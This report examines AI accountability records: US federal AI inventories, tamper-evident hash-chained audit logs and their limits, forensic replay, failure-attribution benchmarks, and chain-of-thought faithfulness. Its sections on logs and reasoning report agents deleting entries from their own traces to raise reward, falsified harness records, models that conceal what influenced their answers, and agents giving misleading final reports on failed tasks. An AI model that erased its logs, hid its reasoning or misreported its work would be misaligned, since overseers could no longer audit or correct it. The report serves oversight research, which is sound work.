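The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes an inventory of federal AI based on agencies' answers to a questionnaire about each use. Most earlier studies of such registers covered one release at a time. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases to see what happens to individual systems' records over time. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped and written over, leaving traces of the earlier text.

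The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611, but it has no identifier that tracks each system from year to year. The 2024 file has no identifiers at all, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one. Das and colleagues first linked entries whose identifiers or titles matched. For the rest, they used software to score every possible pair on the similarity of titles, descriptions and offices, and one researcher reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. The reviewer rejected, for instance, a match between a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool". The researchers matched 1,332 pairs between 2024 and 2025, but could follow only 150 systems through all three years. Some unmatched entries may be systems that agencies renamed, merged or split, rather than new or abandoned ones.

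Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years, because otherwise they might have mistaken a change in the form for an agency's failure to answer. For impact assessments, this left 26 of the 1,332 pairs.

Some information disappeared because OMB rewrote the questionnaire, which went from 10 fields to 62 and then to 36. The 2025 version dropped questions about whether documentation was available and whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17% of entries. OMB also moved common commercial tools into a separate file, where each agency indicated which tasks it used them for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but there were no questions about data or oversight for individual uses. Other parts of the form improved, with blank answers about who had developed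 a system falling from about one in five to under 3%.

Reclassification removed more systems from the reporting requirements. OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one "high-impact" category, and in 2025 agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact systems. Of 272 matched systems in the old categories, 44 fell outside the new one. Sixteen of these went into an intermediate category that required a written justification. The other 28 didn't require one, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of them. The required justifications often contained little about the system. All 32 Department of Justice entries in the intermediate category used the same sentence, which restated the definition.

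Agencies also overwrote their earlier answers. Of 485 matched systems, 102 gained an answer in 2025 on whether they used personally identifiable information, and 90 lost one. The Department of Justice accounted for 100 of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 76 of the losses, so the changes probably reflect how these two departments filled in the form more than any change in the systems.

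The Care Assessment Needs Score, a Veterans Affairs tool that draws on patient records, is one of the systems whose entries lost answers. Its 2024 entry listed data such as medications and laboratory results, gave race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as model features, and stated that the tool used no personally identifiable information. The 2025 entry left all three questions blank.

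The Department of Homeland Security changed its answers about its Hurricane Score between 2024 and 2025 without giving a reason. The score can lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as possible problems, but in 2025 it listed only false positives and no longer included country of origin among the tool's demographic features. It also replaced its description of an established process for contesting outcomes with a statement that the law precluded an appeal. An investigator cannot tell from the entries whether the department changed the tool, its procedures or only the description.

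An answer may be missing from the latest file because OMB dropped the question, the agency reclassified the system or left the field blank, or the system itself changed. A blank may also be temporary. Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most systems after an April 2026 deadline, but the consolidated file does not distinguish pending answers from neglected ones. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changes to the questions, a stated reason for every reclassification, and separate codes for different kinds of missing answer. These changes require little effort, and permanent identifiers would have spared them most of the matching.

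### Does disclosure improve behaviour?

The usual argument for disclosure is that customers, journalists and regulators can see which companies disclose least, which puts pressure on those companies to disclose more. There is reasonable evidence that this pressure affects what companies publish. Between 2023 and 2024, the average score in the transparency index rose from 37 to 58 on the same indicators. Part of the rise came from a change in method, because companies began writing reports for the index. But they also released information that had not been public before, on about 17 indicators each, and Wan and colleagues report that some set up internal processes to do so.

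Rankings seem to put fairly weak pressure on companies to publish documentation. In 2025 only 7 of the 23 companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 14 the year before. Five large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. Customers may have more influence than rankings. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on another company's model.

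None of these studies measured systems before and after disclosure, so they can't show whether publishing more leads to better behaviour. The nearest evidence is in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, which reports a weak positive correlation between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed. This may be because careful developers both write fuller documentation and build better models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* warns against treating documentation as a reliable sign of performance.

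Critics argue that disclosure lets organisations choose flattering facts. Staufer and colleagues' findings support them, as nine of the 30 agents they studied came with published capability benchmarks, often without safety results. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Other documentation seems to exist mainly to satisfy a requirement, like the repeated sentence from the Department of Justice. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, lists compliance certificates and security testing for its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for the tests.

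Outside testing could expose selective reporting, but companies can restrict it by contract. Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used to block it. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, bans benchmarking outright in its terms.

There is better evidence that published claims give later investigators something to check. Cloudflare could identify undeclared crawlers because Perplexity had declared others. The 2024 answers about the Care Assessment Needs Score remain in OMB's public archive, where a patient or journalist can find them and ask Veterans Affairs why they are missing from the next year's entry.

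## How is an audit trail protected, and what does that protection prove?

An organisation's internal logs, unlike the federal inventories, usually have no copy in a public archive, and the staff who run a system can often edit its logs. Engineers therefore build audit trails so that later edits can be detected.

### From event to auditor

The design by Ojewale and colleagues has three layers: capture, store and use. Capture relies on emitters, small pieces of code that engineers attach to tools they already run. One emitter hooks into the training software and logs an event when fine-tuning starts, at each evaluation and whenever the software saves a version. Others record new deployments and changed settings, or log every request to the running model and every response. Emitters cannot detect a committee's decision, so someone enters its owner, reason, scope and conditions in a separate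 command-line program, which adds them to the same log.

All events share a core set of fields. If the health system used this design for NoteAssist, a change of prompt template and a committee approval might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Technical event | Approval event |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | 2 | 3 |
| timestamp | 3 March, 09:14 | 5 March, 16:40 |
| system | deployment pipeline | governance tool |
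| actor | release engineer | committee chair |
| event_type | ServingConfigChanged | Approval |
| model_id | noteassist-2.1 | noteassist-2.1 |
| dataset_id | none | none |
| deployment_id | primary-care | primary-care |
| details | template 7 replaces template 6 | expand to all adult primary care; reason: good pilot results; condition: clinicians review every draft; reference: evaluation report |
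| prev_hash | 7c1e | a94f |
| curr_hash | a94f | 03bd |

Both events carry the same deployment identifier, so an auditor can see that the committee approved the expansion two days after the template changed, and can ask whether the evaluation report covered the new template. If the change were recorded in engineering logs and the approval in separate committee minutes, someone would first have to notice that the two were connected.

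The store layer adds each event to the end of a file. The use layer lets an auditor check the file for alterations, filter it by model or deployment, and export part of it as evidence. For privacy, the emitter on the running model saves a fingerprint of each request and response, with at most a short preview of the text. The safety office could use the fingerprint to confirm that a saved draft was the one NoteAssist produced, but could not recover a lost draft from it.

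Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, did measure a logger for agents on personal computers and found a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds per action, at about 400 actions per second. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a stricter system, which decides whether an agent may use a tool and commits each decision to a database before answering. Writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer could sustain about 58 decisions per second. Shaw ran the tests on a laptop, so a hospital's figures would differ, but a tool that writes one draft per visit would stay far below both rates.

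### The hash chain

The last two fields in the table make edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that matches a given fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and on the fingerprint before it:

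hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function, usually one called SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues start from the fixed word "GENESIS". A four-entry log for NoteAssist could look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
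| 1 | Committee approves limited rollout | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Engineer installs template 7 | 7c1e | a94f |
| 3 | Committee approves wider rollout | a94f | 03bd |
| 4 | Safety office opens review | 03bd | e5d2 |

Suppose someone hides the template change by editing entry 2 to read "template 6". An auditor who recomputes the fingerprint from the new text and 7c1e gets, say, 51f0, which does not match the stored a94f. If the person also replaces a94f with 51f0, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists a94f as its predecessor. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch at entry 3.

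To hide the edit, the editor must recompute entries 2, 3 and 4. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this almost instantly, because the hash function is public and needs no password. The rebuilt chain passes every internal check. But its last fingerprint has changed, perhaps from e5d2 to 9b77, and an outsider who had saved e5d2 would notice. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes such a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint.

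Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the hospital deletes entry 4, the first three still match and nobody has to recompute anything. An auditor who replays the chain can detect the deletion only if they learned the latest fingerprint or the number of entries from somewhere else. Ojewale and colleagues' statement that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log therefore needs this condition for truncation. The witness must also check in often. In Shaw's system, up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint, so an operator could have deleted them before there was any commitment to compare them with.

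If the engineer's template change had never reached the log, the log would have only three entries. Each would follow correctly from the one before, and the witness would have stored a count of three, so no check on the chain could reveal the missing event.

### Signatures, timestamps and erasure

A digital signature is a code that the writer of an entry produces with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It ties the entry to whoever holds the secret key, which the hash chain does not do. If the vendor, the hospital's engineers and the committee each sign their own entries, an engineer who rebuilds the chain cannot forge the committee's entries. Signatures add much less protection when one administrator holds all the keys.

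An outside timestamp prevents an operator who controls the clock from backdating a record. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, the operator sends a fingerprint of the record to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The operator then cannot rewrite a log in August and pass it off as the March version. But the timestamp doesn't show that the recorded event happened. An engineer who writes up a template test in March that never took place can still get a genuine March timestamp for the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about storing fingerprints on a blockchain, which it treats as evidence that a record existed and is unchanged, but not as proof that anybody authorised the action or that the record is true.

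Some systems arrange fingerprints in a tree, hashing them in pairs until a single one remains. Zhang's logger does this, and needs only 448 bytes to prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries. A hospital could use such a proof to show a patient's lawyer one entry without handing over other patients' entries.

An organisation can also delete personal data from an audit trail while keeping the trail tamper-evident. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, each row's fingerprint covers a digest of the sensitive content instead of the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content when its retention period ends and the chain will still pass verification.

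### An intact log can be incomplete or false

With these protections and an outside witness, an auditor can establish that the entries are unaltered and in order. A hash chain does not establish that the recorded events happened (occurrence) or that every event was recorded (completeness). Financial auditors test both of these properties as well, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

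Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Hearsay*. A harness is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually also writes the record. They added a hash chain to the record of one harness, aider, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

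Entries can also go missing by accident. Shaw configured a database to confirm each entry before it was safely on disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that had already reached the client, at least one in each run, and every chain still passed verification. With the safer default setting, Shaw did 65 runs with 13 kinds of injected fault and five runs without faults, and found that no decision returned to the client was missing from the log.

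Because that safer design writes the log entry before the system answers, the log can contain decisions that never reached the client. Shaw counted 287 of these, and another 4,548 that arrived after the client would have stopped waiting. An entry that permits a $450 refund is therefore good evidence that the system permitted it, but the agent may never have issued the refund.

Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot solve the completeness problem. Suppose an agent sends two emails in a month, both approved. In an alternative version of that month, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The logs for both versions are identical, including their signatures. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict for both, but the claim "every email was approved" is true only in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the log cannot settle the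 claim.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which is whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, which is whether the entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. A log that records every database query but omits what the agent asked for has full coverage and poor fidelity.

### Who writes and holds the log

A record is more convincing when the party it concerns did not write it. Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks, with a second model as a check. None kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had no such record at all, and the other three had only an append-only log written by that same software.

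SWE-agent, a popular harness, lost content from its records even without tampering. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the message rejecting it. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

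Agents with access to their own log files are a more obvious risk. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and also without being asked when doing so raised their reward. An organisation can prevent this by having a separate process write the log under an account the agent cannot use. The operator could still tamper with the log, however. Zhang acknowledges that somebody with full administrator rights could stop the logger and rebuild its records.

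Connections between agents and tools create another gap. Many agents reach databases and other services through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, credits its July 2026 release with letting companies control centrally which agents may reach which systems, but criticises the lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is mostly fair, but the release does standardise the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, according to its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Compatible software can therefore follow one request from the agent through the tool server to whatever that server calls. The same release deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and points developers to outside tools, chiefly OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software.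 It also removes the session identifier that used to link related calls. A deployer can now link the records of a tool call more easily, but somebody still has to decide what each server should log and check that it does.

For NoteAssist, the vendor might hold the prompts and model versions while the hospital holds the signed notes. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations which will not share raw logs exchange signed pointers. The vendor would publish a reference to a log entry, with a few harmless fields such as the model version and a fingerprint of the content. If the vendor later showed the entry to an auditor, the auditor could confirm that it was the original. This only works if both sides use the same identifiers, and a pointer cannot help if the vendor never logged the event or has since deleted the entry.

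### Testing for missing entries

The most practical test is to reconcile the log with a record that somebody else keeps for another reason. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents, and a person must approve the recipient and attachment before each external email. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

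For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent logged a confirmation click in its chat window, but the server's log has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim that every email met the policy. The firm can't tell whether a third email met the policy because it lost the server's log for that hour. The gateway's log also lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and chained log lists only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. One well-supported exception can disprove the claim, but confirming it requires matching every delivery in the gateway's log to an approval.

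Other systems' logs can also be checked against separate records. A bank statement would show a refund even if its log entry was missing. NoteAssist writes a draft whenever a clinician closes a visit, so the hospital can compare closed visits in its patient database with drafts in the log. That comparison would not reveal an unlogged template change. To detect one, the hospital would need something like dated backups of the settings.

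Dai and colleagues automated the comparison. Their second log recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started, and the files it changed. They compared each log with the other to find both omitted and invented content. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for invented content raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Because the operator could have rewritten the second log too, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the second log exactly. A customer whose contract forbids the provider from storing calls could not do this last check.

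If a trusted counter numbers every action, gaps in the numbers reveal lost records, but an action that bypasses the counter leaves no gap. When no single record covers everything, Theodoro estimates the total number of actions from the overlap between incomplete records, as ecologists estimate animal populations by recapturing tagged animals. Suppose 120 actions appear in both the logs and the final state of the database, 80 appear only in the logs, and 30 appear only in the database. The estimated number missing from both is 80 × 30 ÷ 120 = 20, which brings the estimated total to 250.

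Theodoro tested this on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the logging components. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs had failed integrity checks, mostly because of timing problems. If those runs count as failures, the method no longer clearly meets the 90% target set in advance. Without the database's final state, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had affected both logs.

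The formula assumes that actions missing from the logs are as likely as any others to show up in the database. In a simulation where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the database could not show, the interval contained the true total only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. The estimate would look normal, so an auditor would have to find that problem by examining how the logs work. Even a correct estimate gives only the number of missing actions, so the auditor would still have to find out what they were.

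## Can logs show what an AI system did in one case, and why?

Suppose NoteAssist's log is complete and unaltered. The safety office picks one visit where the draft left out a repeat scan, and tries to find out what the system did and why. With good records, the office can usually work out what the system did if it is patient. The reason is harder to establish, because several causes could have produced the same sequence of events.

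### What a reconstruction needs

The draft depended on the model and on everything the model received with that request. To reconstruct it, the office needs:

- the exact model version, not just the model's name
- the full context, meaning the prompt template, the patient's data and any earlier messages, as the model received them
- the documents that the software retrieved, such as a follow-up guideline, in that day's wording
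- the settings, including how much randomness the software allowed
- the results that any tools returned, such as an answer from the laboratory database

Some of this evidence disappears within seconds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which defines AI forensics as investigating an AI system after an incident to a standard that would survive a challenge in court, ranks the evidence by how quickly it is lost. The model's intermediate calculations, held in chip memory, are lost first, sometimes before the request has finished. The assembled context is lost next, unless the operator's software saves it. Logs, document stores and saved agent traces last longer. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data last longest.

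Document stores need particular care because they remain available after the event, but their contents can change. If the hospital revised its guideline in May, an investigator who opens the store in August will read text that the model did not receive in March.

Whoever first notices the harm may have trouble getting this evidence. The short-lived evidence exists only if somebody set up logging beforehand, and the durable evidence, which is often the best for explaining a cause, usually stays with the model's provider.

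### Replaying a request

Running a request again may give a different result, even when everything that went into the original was saved. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "repeat" has a 70% chance and "routine" a 30% chance at the point where the draft turns to follow-up, the same input will lead to a repeat scan on some runs and routine care on others. Operators can turn the randomness off, but small rounding differences between servers can still change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal probabilities.

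Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other reasons why a replay can differ. The provider may have updated the model or routed the request to a different one, and the document store or a tool's data may have changed. An investigator should therefore give the model the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again. That also prevents an agent from resending an email during the replay.

A single replay proves little, because even if it gives a good draft, the original omission may have been due to chance. Replaying the visit many times, with and without a single change, is more informative. If the draft omits the scan in 30 of 100 runs with template 7 and in 2 of 100 with template 6, the office has good evidence that the new template raised the risk, although it still cannot be sure that this patient's draft would have included the scan under the old one.

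Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that records may be enough to replay a decision but not to judge it. In one example, a fraud system gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72. The payment goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75, but it later turns out to be fraudulent. With the model and the inputs, an investigator can reproduce the score. To judge the decision, the investigator also needs to know why the company chose 0.75 and whether that threshold suited this type of transaction.

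Solozobov scored four kinds of system on six groups of information that a decision record should hold. Rule-based software fills five of the six by design. Agents fill none, because a decision may be spread over several agents, with different companies holding the evidence. The scores come from Solozobov's own analysis, not an experiment.

### Full, partial and no access to the model

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented case through three investigations. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent. Over several weeks, the agent begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an instruction hidden in text the agent read, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool.

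| Investigator | What it can examine | What it establishes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (full access) | Weights, training data and configuration, plus runtime records | Poisoned training examples are linked to the steering | High |
| Firm (partial access) | Logs, prompts, document store, tool traces | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
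| Regulator (no access) | Outputs, and whatever the others hand over | The harmful pattern is systematic, but its source could be the model or the inputs | Low |

The confidence levels are illustrative, since nobody has yet tried the method on a set of real investigations. Even with full access, investigators may learn less than the top row suggests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the techniques for tracing behaviour back to training data as often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because the firm and the regulator both depend on it for the evidence that would show it was at fault.

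The provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator starts work, so the regulator may be testing a different system from the one that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration and documents behind it. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a similar link at nine providers and found it at none of them.

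The hospital in the NoteAssist case has partial access. It can replay visits to test whether the template, the guideline or a missing scan result explains the omission. If none of them does, the model is the most likely remaining cause, but the hospital cannot look inside it.

### When a record can answer a factual question

Even a full reconstruction may not answer a court's or regulator's question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether it does. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment or whether a person was able to intervene. It does not cover properties of many decisions taken together, such as fairness.

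By Janssen's definition, a record E answers a question D if some procedure f can work out the true answer from E alone in every case D covers. No such procedure exists if two histories leave the same record but have different true answers, as in Zhao's proof about the unlogged email.

Under Janssen's criterion, a record can answer such a question only if it contains both typing and the relation the answer depends on. Typing means labels that connect the recorded events to the categories in the question, such as "protected data" or "external channel". The relation might be whether one item came from another, or whether an authorisation was still valid when an agent used it.

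His main example has two agents in one organisation. Agent A may read a deal room that holds confidential, market-moving information. Agent B may send messages to a trading desk. An information barrier is supposed to stop what A reads from reaching the traders. With invented details, the log might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Action | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | Reads file 418 | Yes |
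| 10:09 | B | Sends message 77 to the trading desk | Yes |

In one version, B wrote the message from public news. In another, A saved a takeover price in shared notes that nobody logged, and B copied it from there. The log is the same in both, so it cannot show whether the barrier was breached. Checking each action against the access rules would not have caught the breach in the second version either, because A was allowed to read and B was allowed to send.

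To show whether confidential information crossed the barrier, the record needs labels that mark file 418 as confidential and the trading desk as on the wrong side of the barrier, and a link that shows whether message 77 drew on the file. With only the labels, an investigator has grounds for suspicion but can't tell whether the message drew on the file. The link would show that, but without the labels the investigator wouldn't know the file was protected.

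Under a stricter definition, the barrier holds only if B would have sent the same message had A read something else. Checking this means comparing the actual run with one that did not happen, so a log of the actual run is not enough without further knowledge of how the system works.

Janssen claims only that labels and relations are necessary. A record can contain both and still be false or incomplete. Software may also not track how information moves, for instance when a summary drops its sources or a person reads something on one screen and types it into another.

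The argument that labels and relations are necessary is sound but close to true by definition, since Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks them. It is less clear how often real logs lack them, and how much investigators can work out without them. If the log had saved the text of message 77, and the text quoted the takeover price, most investigators would not need a formal label. Janssen allows for this by accepting the same information in a "functionally equivalent form".

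He plans to test the criterion on three panels of experts. One will get a plain action log, one a log with links between events, and one a log with links and legal labels. If the first panel answers the relational questions as well as the third, the criterion is false or trivial. As of July 2026 he had not recruited the panels.

The criterion applies to NoteAssist too. To show that the model received a scan result but didn't use it in a draft, the log must link that result to the model's context for that draft. If the log shows only that the result arrived on the same day as the draft, the office has reason to investigate but not proof.

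### Finding the step that caused a failure

An agent may take dozens of steps, and an investigator wants to know which one made the run fail. Researchers call this failure attribution. They usually test it by giving the trace of a failed run to a language model, called the judge, and comparing its choice with a human's. Later tests followed the design of Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 runs, and people designed them in the other 58. The first methods found the right step in 25.5% of the runs in one of these groups and 8.8% in the other.

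The best scores have at least doubled since then. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the 126 runs. GPT-5.5 did best, with 45.2%, against 11.9% for random guessing. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on algorithm-built teams and 29.1% on human-designed ones. For the algorithm-built teams, the highest published score cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) is 51.6%. An investigator who relied on such a tool would still begin at the wrong step about half the time, and more often with the human-designed teams.

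LLM judges are better at identifying the agent at fault than the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o picked the right agent in 59.8% of the runs by human-designed teams but the right step in only 6.9%. Engineers can use a judge's answer to decide which component to examine, but the judge may have blamed that component for something it did correctly.

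Some failures may not have a single cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 traces and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code.

Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed much more. Their agreement was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 on 86 longer programming runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Customer-service tasks have fixed rules and a clear goal, so they probably leave less room for opinion than reviewing a follow-up plan does.

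Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs in a simulated airline and a simulated shop instead of relying on opinion. At each point in a failed run, they checked whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. They defined the decisive step as the agent's first change to the database that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by handing the customer to a human.

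For those runs, people by convention label the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67% to 96% of runs in three of the test sets. It beat GPT-4o and every other method that Naagarajan and Streif tried on those sets. On the failures with a real decisive step, the same rule did little better than guessing. A high score can therefore reflect where people put the labels more than skill at diagnosis.

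NoteAssist's missing scan resembles these early stops. Perhaps no step made the omission impossible to correct, since a clinician could still have added the scan after the draft appeared.

Artificial test data can also make judges look too good. *Who&When Pro* created 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs from one agent system. A simple word-count classifier that scored the reasoning at each step in isolation found every error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% with access to the whole trace.

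In that system, the agent's reasoning also stopped after the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added task-related reasoning after the error, because the models had learned to rely on where the text stopped. Results on failures that agents caused without injected errors are more relevant to a real investigation. On 55 such failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time.

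### Does written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the record of reasons that the safety office wants. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what shaped the answer.

The standard test of faithfulness is to give a model a hint to the answer of a test question, then check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended this kind of test to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) over 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Faithfulness therefore varies widely between models, and one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

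In these tests the hint is usually in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) covers both with 5,000 test cases. In each, the model could learn something about the user, such as liberal or conservative views, before it answered a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, with identical wording in both. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

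Gema and colleagues also asked each question without any information about the user, and counted only cases where the model then took no firm position. With the information, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's preference in every condition. They then checked how many of those answers had accompanying reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 open-weight models they tested, that share was lower when the information came from a tool than from a message, and also lower when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

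An auditor would worry most about answers that follow the preference when the reasoning does not state any such decision. If C is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those with a stated decision, the rate of unstated tailoring is

U = C × (1 − V)

For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those come with a stated decision, then U = 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

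A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the reasoning contained such a decision. A second judge found higher rates for every model but the same overall pattern, so it is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Instructions helped only partly. When Gema and colleagues told models to attribute information to its source, the gap between user messages and tools narrowed for seven of the 15 models, in some cases because unstated tailoring became more common with user messages. Telling models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

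NoteAssist resembles the tool condition because it gets most of its material from the patient record, the laboratory database and the guideline store. The same gap may not appear in clinical drafts, since scan results are very different from opinions on refugee policy. But the office would be unwise to assume that a document had no influence just because it does not appear in the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A short text cannot report everything in a very large calculation, so it may be accurate but incomplete. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it helps an investigator less, because the missing influence may be the one under investigation.

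### Agents' reports on their own work

Agents also end a task with a message about what they did, and busy users may read only that. The failed runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied typically ended with a fluent reply and no error, even though the agent hadn't finished the task. A successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human. When Naagarajan and Streif asked another language model to judge the runs, it called 99% of them failures, so its verdicts were almost useless.

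A detector that read the model's internal calculations was better at separating failed runs from successful ones than a detector that compared the text of the transcripts. The first scored 0.79 and the second 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary logs do not contain these calculations, and a deployer that rents its model usually cannot get them.

An agent's final message can also mislead by omission. Suppose an agent reports that it has reviewed a patient's test results but doesn't mention that one file failed to open. A manager who sees only the message could miss the failure, even though the error is in the trace.

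An investigator is safer comparing the final message with the tool results in the trace and with the state of the files or database afterwards. Naagarajan and Streif judged success by the final state of the database.

### What written reasoning is still good for

Recorded reasoning is useful for finding possible causes to test. If an outdated guideline appears in NoteAssist's reasoning, the office can test whether it led to the scan being left out by replaying the visit many times without the guideline and checking whether the scan returns to the drafts.

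Recording an agent's reasoning also helps to locate errors. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from their 311 runs, three judge models identified the faulty step 42 to 46 percentage points less often. The benefit may be smaller in real failures, because the errors in these runs were injected and were often visible in the reasoning.

The reasoning is worth keeping even when the log already has the final answer. *Lie to Me* reports that models mentioned hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison relied on matching keywords. Gema and colleagues had two other models look for answers that followed the user's preference. Also showing them the reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini wherever the information came from, but it helped the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only when the information was in the user's message.

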